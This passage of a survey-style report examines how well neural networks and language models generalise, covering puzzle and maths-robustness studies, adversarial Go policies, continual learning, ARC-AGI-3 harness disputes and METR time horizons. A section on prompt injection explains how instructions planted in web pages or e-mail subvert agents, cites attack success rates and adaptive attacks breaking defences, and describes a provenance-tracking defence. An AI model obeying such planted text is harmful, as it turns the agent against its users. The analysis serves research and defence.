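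Proponents can reply that a model trained on much of the web has data containing a great many forms of copying, so the data do favour the right rule. But Marcus quotes Sutskever, who is no opponent of deep learning, as saying that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which Sutskever considers a fundamental problem.

### Reasoning beyond the training data

Zhao and colleagues ran a modern version of Marcus's experiment to test chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The problems used two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). Each problem applied two operations in a row.

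The models got both the reasoning and the answer right 100% of the time on combinations of operations they had trained on. That figure fell to 0.01% on a held-out combination, moving the first letter to the end twice, even though the models had practised each operation in other combinations. Their written reasoning was still correct every time, but the answer was almost always wrong. Models trained on the operations in one order and tested on the reverse order wrote the wrong steps but got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

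A tiny amount of new data fixed much of the problem. The models quickly learned unseen combinations when these made up about 0.015% of the examples in a further round of training. This fits the skeptics' third premise, since the data moved the boundary, but it also shows how little data that can take. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that 1% exposure to a new setting was enough for a skill to transfer.

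The experiment is weaker evidence about large models, because a network trained on only two letter operations has had little chance to learn that operations in general can be combined freely. Zhao and colleagues did find similar trends when they fine-tuned existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on their data, but they acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can measure how much a test differs from a commercial model's training data. There appears to be no published retest on a 2026 frontier model.

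### Mathematics problems with the details changed

A more practical test is to alter questions that models answer well. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. In further sets, they added either clauses that made the problem harder or one clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

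| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two further conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions barely affected the stronger models, and the statistical evidence that it affected the weaker ones is disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original questions as exact. Critics led by Desi Ivanova pointed out that those 100 questions are themselves a sample, so the score is only an estimate. Mirzadeh's group concedes that the differences are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

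Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model that has learned to use them all will usually be right, but it will get questions like this one wrong. Children make this kind of mistake too, so it doesn't show that a model cannot reason. But the weakness matters in ordinary use, because real documents are full of irrelevant numbers.

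No 2026 model appears to have a published result on these questions. Accuracy with the irrelevant clause rose by 14 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so later models have probably improved further. Their scores on FrontierMath, whose problems are unpublished, make it hard to believe that they merely recall answers, but that test was not designed to measure distraction. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests distraction more directly. It gives seven open models logic problems whose decisive and distracting clauses can be varied separately. Models can get deceptively high scores on whether a solution exists by answering "yes" too often, so the test also makes them produce the solution.

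### Apple's puzzles and the replies

Several of the same Apple researchers then wrote *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the most widely debated paper on the subject. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom.

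The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when given the solution algorithm, they failed at roughly the same puzzle size.

#### Objections to the test

Critics objected that some of the puzzles were mathematically impossible, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found such cases in the river-crossing test. Shojaee and colleagues later limited that puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, even though the three-pair version can be solved in 11 moves.

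Another objection concerned the 64,000-token limit. If each move takes about ten tokens, a full solution needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The researchers therefore dropped the cases above 12 disks. But the limit cannot explain the failures on smaller puzzles, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. The same issue arose in the 2026 test of logic problems, where one model often exceeded its output limit on moderately sized problems and those runs counted as wrong.

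*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models had to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the solution itself. Several did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure reasoning, and compared tool use to a student solving an integral with software in an exam meant to test understanding. That comparison is less persuasive when the question is whether AI can do intellectual work, since professionals use software all the time. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it may show little more than recall.

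#### What a sudden collapse means

A sharp drop in accuracy on longer tasks can come from small errors adding up rather than from a missing ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete about 73% of five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and practically no ten-disk ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reduces these errors by giving each move to a separate model call and repeating the call until one answer leads every other by a fixed number of votes. With 99% accuracy and a required lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 100 million, according to the paper's formula. Using relatively small models, the system solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error. However, people had divided the task into steps beforehand, which is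 often the hard part of real work.

Error rates do not explain the whole pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and in the river-crossing puzzle it sometimes made an error after only four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer large river-crossing puzzles because these are rarer on the web. This is the distribution-shift argument again, and it withstands the objections better than the rest of the study.

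*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent retest. It used nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It again reports abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%, and finds that longer reasoning does not reliably help. Utsho and colleagues interpret the abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching. But the paper also includes a formula under which a constant error rate produces an abrupt drop, so the drops can't show which explanation is right. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, for which no comparable result seems to exist.

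### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for the inputs that would do the most damage to a particular model, which nobody did in the tests above. The model was KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. The adversary could succeed without becoming good at Go, because it only had to beat that one opponent.

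An adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateurs could beat the adversary. Its main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late. A competent human player would notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other top programs that the adversary had never trained against.

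KataGo's average performance was already superhuman, so the result is an unusually clear example of a system that performs well on average but fails in the worst case. Such rings are probably rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so training on millions more ordinary games might not have corrected the mistake.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tseng and colleagues from the same group, tested three defences. The first, made by KataGo's developers, was to add examples of the ring attack to its training. The second was to train an attacker and defender against each other in repeated rounds. The third was to build a Go program around a different kind of network, a vision transformer. The defences often stopped the attack they had been trained on, but the researchers then trained a new adversary against each defence. These adversaries won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games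 respectively, mostly with variations on the ring attack.

The Go results are about as close as experiments have come to confirming that training data changes where worst-case failures occur without removing them. A Go program should also be easy to defend, since the game's rules are fixed, a computer can score every game, and training games are unlimited. The attackers did have the advantage of unlimited practice against a copy of the program whose weights never changed.

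### Instructions hidden in an agent's input

For language-model agents, the most important worst-case failure is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. A standard transformer has no separate channel for commands, so the user's request and the planted text reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and the model has to learn which to follow.

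*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to subvert 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, only about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports the effect of repeated attempts on a test built from strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63.0% of the time. Competing models did worse. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so Opus 4.5 resisted some attacks consistently.

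Specialised defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, and their failure rates may well be lower. But a low average rate is reassuring only if nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures, and agents that read the open web may encounter inputs chosen by attackers.

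### Do explicit symbols solve the problem?

Marcus recommends hybrids called neurosymbolic systems. His favourite example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, but a language model with a code interpreter or Lean also counts.

The symbolic part gives guarantees that a network cannot. An interpreter will move 15 disks or 50 without losing track, and Lean will reject a proof with a gap, however persuasive it sounds. Explicit rules can also limit prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that places an ordinary program around a model to track where each piece of data came from and block actions that untrusted data should not influence. This protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, a modest drop from the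 84% completed by an undefended system.

The guarantees cover only what the rules express. A program that calculates 44 + 58 + 88 − 5 runs without error but gives the wrong number of kiwis. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures what the mathematician meant. KataGo, which like AlphaGo is a hybrid by Marcus's standard, lost because its tree search relied on the network's estimate of which stones were safe.

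Whether tool-using language models prove Marcus right depends on how "alone" is read. They support him on the scale-only reading, because developers got exact computation by adding symbolic tools, as he had long urged, and not just by enlarging the network. On the current-practice reading, the tools are part of the method, so their success supports the proponents. That success is also compatible with the learned-core reading, since the network still decides when to use a tool and writes the program that the tool runs.

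Marcus argues that language models need more than tools. He told Hoffmann that they have no real representation of what a man, a woman or a boat is, and so they make absurd mistakes in river-crossing puzzles. A code interpreter doesn't supply that kind of representation, so if a model writes a program that wrongly subtracts the small kiwis from the total, the interpreter can't detect the mistake.

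## Learning new things after training

A model's mistake with the five small kiwis would matter less if the model learned a lasting lesson from being corrected, as a person usually would. Deployed language models don't, because their weights stay fixed after training. Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and the AI researcher François Chollet each think such models lack something essential for learning, but they disagree about what.

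### What happens to new information

A deployed model can use new information, such as how a company organizes its files, only while that information is in its context, the text it receives as input. Once the conversation ends or the software that manages the context removes the information, the model can recover it only from notes saved to a file.

Changing the weights requires more training, and training on new material tends to damage old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a network with two weights can show how it happens. Suppose the output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the network has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. It is then trained only to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w1 affects the output for this input, so gradient descent raises w1 to 3 and leaves w2 at 1. The network now gives the right output for (1, 0), but its output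 for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right output for both inputs, but gradient descent doesn't find them because the old example is no longer in the training data, so the error on it doesn't affect the weight updates.

The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, this leads to 3 and −1. Another common method is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks (*DYNA*, 2026). *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) freezes all the original weights and trains small additions that adjust the network's internal signals. Similar tasks share an addition, and each task also gets a small private one that later tasks cannot overwrite. This led to less forgetting than other methods that train small additions.

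*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that pre-training reduces forgetting in large models without eliminating it. Much of the remaining forgetting may occur in one part of the model. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models while training them on new text. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings (the last-layer weights that produce a score for each token) of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, a one-line change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without slowing the new learning. Repairing the same weights after training undid less than 5% of the forgetting.

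That is a large gain for a small adjustment, and it needs no old data, which a company adapting someone else's model often doesn't have. But at least a third of the forgetting remained after a single change of material, and an assistant that learned from its work every day would go through thousands of such changes.

### Sutton: goals and consequences

Sutton objects first to what language models learn from. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, because without one no action is better than another. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't change what comes next in the text. A model trained this way learns what a person did in a situation, while an animal learns from the results of its own actions. A deployed model's weights also don't change when events contradict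 its predictions.

He wants an agent that learns throughout its life from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. It would have four parts:

- a **policy**, which selects actions;
- a **value function**, which estimates how well things are going;
- a **perception** component, which keeps track of the current situation;
- a **transition model**, which predicts what each action would lead to.

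The value function lets an agent learn before the final result is known. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece, and now estimates 60%. The rise immediately reinforces the capture. This method, temporal difference learning, gives feedback at every step, while reinforcement learning for language models often gives one reward for thousands of tokens. The transition model can learn from even more, since its predictions can be checked against everything the agent observes.

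Sutton also argues that such learning can never stop, because the world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody can supply all the necessary knowledge in advance. He calls this the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and no training set includes them.

Patel objected that reinforcement learning already gives language models goals, such as proving a theorem. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He thereby concedes that developers can add a goal to a language model. His reply also doesn't cover agents that browse websites or run experiments, because they can't compute the results of their actions beforehand. His argument about learning after deployment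 is therefore the strongest part of his case.

Patel then asked why a language model could not at least be the starting point for an agent that learns from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that researchers who begin with human knowledge have always ended up locked into it. He described this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson*, and it may well repeat, but it is a generalisation about researchers and does not identify a technical barrier.

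They also disagreed about imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's point that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but considers imitation a thin layer on top of trial and error. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. If he is right, laboratories have started with the thin layer. But most of the work covered by this report's definition of general intelligence depends on imitation.

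### LeCun: a model of the physical world

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. An agent with a good world model can try out actions in it before taking them, so it needs less trial and error. Text describes the world, but people learn much of what they know about moving objects by watching and handling them.

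Training a network to predict video pixel by pixel might seem to be the obvious solution. But most pixels depend on details that are both unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) avoids this problem by making its predictions in a compressed form:

1. An encoder network converts part of a video into a list of numbers, called a representation.
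2. A second encoder does the same for another part, such as the next few seconds.
3. A predictor network takes the first representation and estimates the second. In a robot, it also receives the action the robot is about to take.
4. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the actual second representation.

Since the system never has to reproduce the pixels, its encoders can leave out whatever doesn't help prediction. They could also produce the same numbers for every video, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Designers prevent this, for example, by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first instead of training it directly.

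To plan with the trained system, a robot can first encode a picture of its goal. It then runs many possible action sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the encoded picture. After carrying out the first action, it looks again and makes a new plan.

The best evidence so far is the robot that used Meta's V-JEPA 2 to move unfamiliar objects. According to Transformer, however, this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has the much more ambitious aim of extending it to cause and effect in general, including business goals that people break down into steps and smaller steps.

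Large laboratories now share LeCun's interest in world models. Google DeepMind, for example, announced plans in early 2025 for massive generative models that simulate the world. LeCun's more distinctive proposal is that a system should predict abstract representations. No published comparison yet shows that this leads to more general intelligence than predicting text or images.

### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

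In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system highly skilled by giving it a great deal of knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If one chess player reaches a certain level after 200 games and another after 20 million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each game.

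Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It accepts that today's reasoning models can automate any field in which the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. But it argues that their reasoning is tied to such fields, while people can reason about things they know little about. Developers can extend the models to more fields by collecting data and building verifiers, but under Chollet's definition this adds skill, not necessarily intelligence.

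#### How much data people and machines need

In the usual comparisons, people learn from far less data than machines do. A learner driver in Florida does 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven more than 130,000 times that distance. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years. Reading Chinchilla's training text at that rate would take roughly 150 such lifetimes.

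Both comparisons leave out what people already have when they start. A 16-year-old has a brain shaped by evolution and has spent years watching things move. Pre-training gives a machine some of the same head start, and developers can copy the result into any number of systems, which Sutton himself considers a huge saving. The amount of experience a trained system needs to learn its next skill is therefore more informative than the amount needed to build it.

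The size of the gap still matters wherever data are scarce. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that AI developers will probably find more efficient learning methods quickly, since human learning proves that such methods are possible. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that efficient learning cannot extract knowledge from data that nobody has collected. Much of what a chip manufacturer's staff know has never been written down, and recording it would take months at least. Both could be right, since a learner that needs fewer examples still needs someone to have collected them.

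### The ARC-AGI tests

The three versions of ARC-AGI are the best-known attempts to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it. All three are designed to rely only on knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as that objects persist and that some shapes enclose others.

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a typical task, the first grid contains green outlines, and in the second the spaces inside them have turned yellow. People take about 30 seconds on average. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires several steps or rules, and takes people about 300 seconds. A task might include a small key linking shapes to colours, and the test-taker has to realise that the number of holes in a shape determines its colour.

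ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the objective. Each game has at least six levels, and the later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through a maze while dealing with guards and moving patrols.

| Test | System | Score |
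|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the 2020 competition | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Test-time training, 2024 competition | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early reasoning models, 2025 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the 2025 competition | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at launch in March 2026 | 0.37% |
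| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 1.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The competition entries had to work with limited computing power, so they aren't directly comparable with commercial models. The launch score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 figures come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

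The competition winners of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, which briefly trains the network on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. This fully counts as learning after deployment because it changes the weights. Frontier models later did much better with fixed weights, by writing out long chains of reasoning. Without such reasoning, base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

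#### Doubts about the first two versions

Practice may explain much of the high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours (3 as green, 6 as magenta), although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The foundation concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model's training. It suspects that frontier models have trained, deliberately or not, on very large numbers of similar puzzles, which a model can generate and check by itself. If so, a score above 90% shows skill at this type of puzzle but is much weaker evidence of learning efficiency.

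#### How to read an ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency directly, by counting actions. A model's score on a completed level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human reference is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%, as The Decoder explains. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the reference would score about 63%, so Astra's 62.7% does not mean that it failed 37% of the games.

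The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, estimated from the official game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### The dispute over harnesses

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on what the harness lets it remember. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI, reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest parts of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed two general settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public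 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

Chollet replied in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report them clearly. An experiment with Duke University had shown why he draws this distinction. With a harness written by hand for one known game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the skill came from the people who wrote the harness.

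ARC Prize now reports two results for each model. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's two best scores came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

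The weights were identical in every run, so the 36-point gap at the maximum setting comes from memory. Astra could work out nearly all of the games, but it was much worse at choosing which conclusions to write down for later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to make that choice, and the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. Neither score is definitive, but comparing scores from different harnesses is an error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

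A software vendor has since claimed an even larger benefit from memory and tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 running with the SDK, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. The vendor was testing its own product, so the result carries little weight without an independent check.

#### What Astra's games mean for the three arguments

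In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In these games, it met Chollet's standard of learning a new skill from as little experience as a person needs. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to remain less efficient than people, even on games it could finish.

ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events, unlike most real situations. Counting actions also leaves out the cost of computation. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Outsiders also can't tell how many similar games Astra played in training, and the same doubt applies to the earlier versions.

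In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton says that AI has produced no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. His former student Khurram Javed narrows this to models built from concepts that the system discovered itself. Astra's notes look like a counterexample, at least in a tiny world. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan sequences of moves. When a different harness allowed it to write programs, it built separate solvers for the maze, guards and patrols in tu93, along with a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This is learning from consequences, although everything Astra learned was stored in its context and files rather than its weights.

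LeCun's argument is less affected, because the friction between a robot's gripper and a wet glass is harder to describe in symbols than a grid with 16 colours and a handful of rules.

### Can memory take the place of new weights?

Proponents can therefore reply that learning within a long context may be enough. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for short tasks, since the designers wanted people to be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes, but a job lasts for months or years. Patel points out that new employees are useful largely because of what they absorb about the company and its clients, and summarising a year of that into one context would lose a great deal.

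The alternative is to build a lasting memory around the model. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursa*, using a simulated law firm with 9,288 files. The system first studied the files, wrote itself a guide to them and practised on tasks it had made up. It then attempted 150 training tasks and used feedback to diagnose its failures and revise its written instructions, keeping only revisions that fixed errors without causing new ones. The model's weights never changed. On 100 other tasks, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another.

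Some of what the model learned resembles professional judgement. One task asked for the firm's latest signed merger agreement with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers. Before training, the model accepted only clauses with that exact heading. Afterwards it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", read what each clause actually restricted, and found a later agreement that qualified.

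Most of the improvement came from the training tasks with feedback, while studying the files and practising on self-made tasks hardly changed the scores. This kind of learning therefore still depends on a verifier, in this case another language model applying a marking scheme. Zhu and colleagues ran five rounds of revision but report results from the second round for one model and the first for the other, which suggests that the improvement soon stopped.

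Written notes can hold only what someone can put into words. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. They relearn over two or three years by watching their feet, and no set of instructions could replace that practice. Legal research is much easier to write down, so memory built around a model may help a lot with office work but little with robots.

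### Retraining more often, or differently

Developers can also update the weights frequently. The company Cursor does this with its code-completion model, which it trains on pooled data from many users. A large, varied batch makes it less likely that one new example will overwrite old knowledge. Javed accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. Updating the whole model on that user's example alone would damage what it already knew.

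Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to solve this problem. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes to training. The first gives every weight its own learned step size. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights it concerns. The second, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights. Ordinary training starts with random weights but gradually loses their variety, which makes it harder for the network to learn anything new.

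Sutton and his colleagues have published continual backprop in *Nature*, but they have not yet combined it with learned step sizes in a large system. Sutton hopes to do so in the next couple of years. Javed doubts that anyone could add the methods to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. If he is right, a developer would have to train a new foundation model from scratch.

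If that is correct, today's models would be a dead end in Sutton's sense, and their successors would have to start again. But those successors would still be neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so Sutton's success would refute the proponents' case for current practice and support the learned-core reading of deep learning.

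## Reliability over long tasks

Most paid work takes far longer than an ARC-AGI-3 game, and small errors add up over a long job as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. Yann LeCun has built a general argument against language models on this fact. Suppose a model makes a fatal error at each step with probability e, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is then

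(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the model completes 37% of 100-step tasks but only about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises success at 1,000 steps to 37%, but at 10,000 steps the model completes only about one task in 22,000. On these assumptions, with any error rate above zero, a long enough task will almost certainly fail.

Proponents can use the same formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, where e is the error rate per step. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step therefore extends the task a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. The formula implies that some tasks will always be too long, but it sets no limit on the length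 a model can manage as its error rate falls.

### When agents catch their own mistakes

The argument's weakest assumption is that every error is fatal. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 95% of its mistakes before they do any damage. Its effective error rate is then 0.05%, and it completes 61% of 1,000-step tasks instead of one in 23,000. Programmers similarly make frequent mistakes but catch many of them through compiler errors and failing tests.

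Language-model agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by a later model. They found that the newer generation was much better at adapting after a mistake, while older models tended to repeat the action that had failed. But agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to search for relevant information. An agent can't correct a mistake it hasn't noticed, and it may not notice that it has misread an instruction, because this produces no error message.

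The independence assumption can also fail in the other direction. An agent that misunderstands the assignment at the start may carry out every later step competently and still produce the wrong thing. Whether real agents do better or worse than the formula predicts therefore has to be measured.

### How METR measures a time horizon

LeCun's e is hard to measure outside puzzles, because nobody can say what counts as one step in a task like debugging a program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It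 estimates the length when it has no reliable timings.

METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, T50, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

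The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or outside contractors. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace two days of an experienced employee's work.

A 50% success rate is also an average, and results vary a good deal between tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

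### The results so far

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
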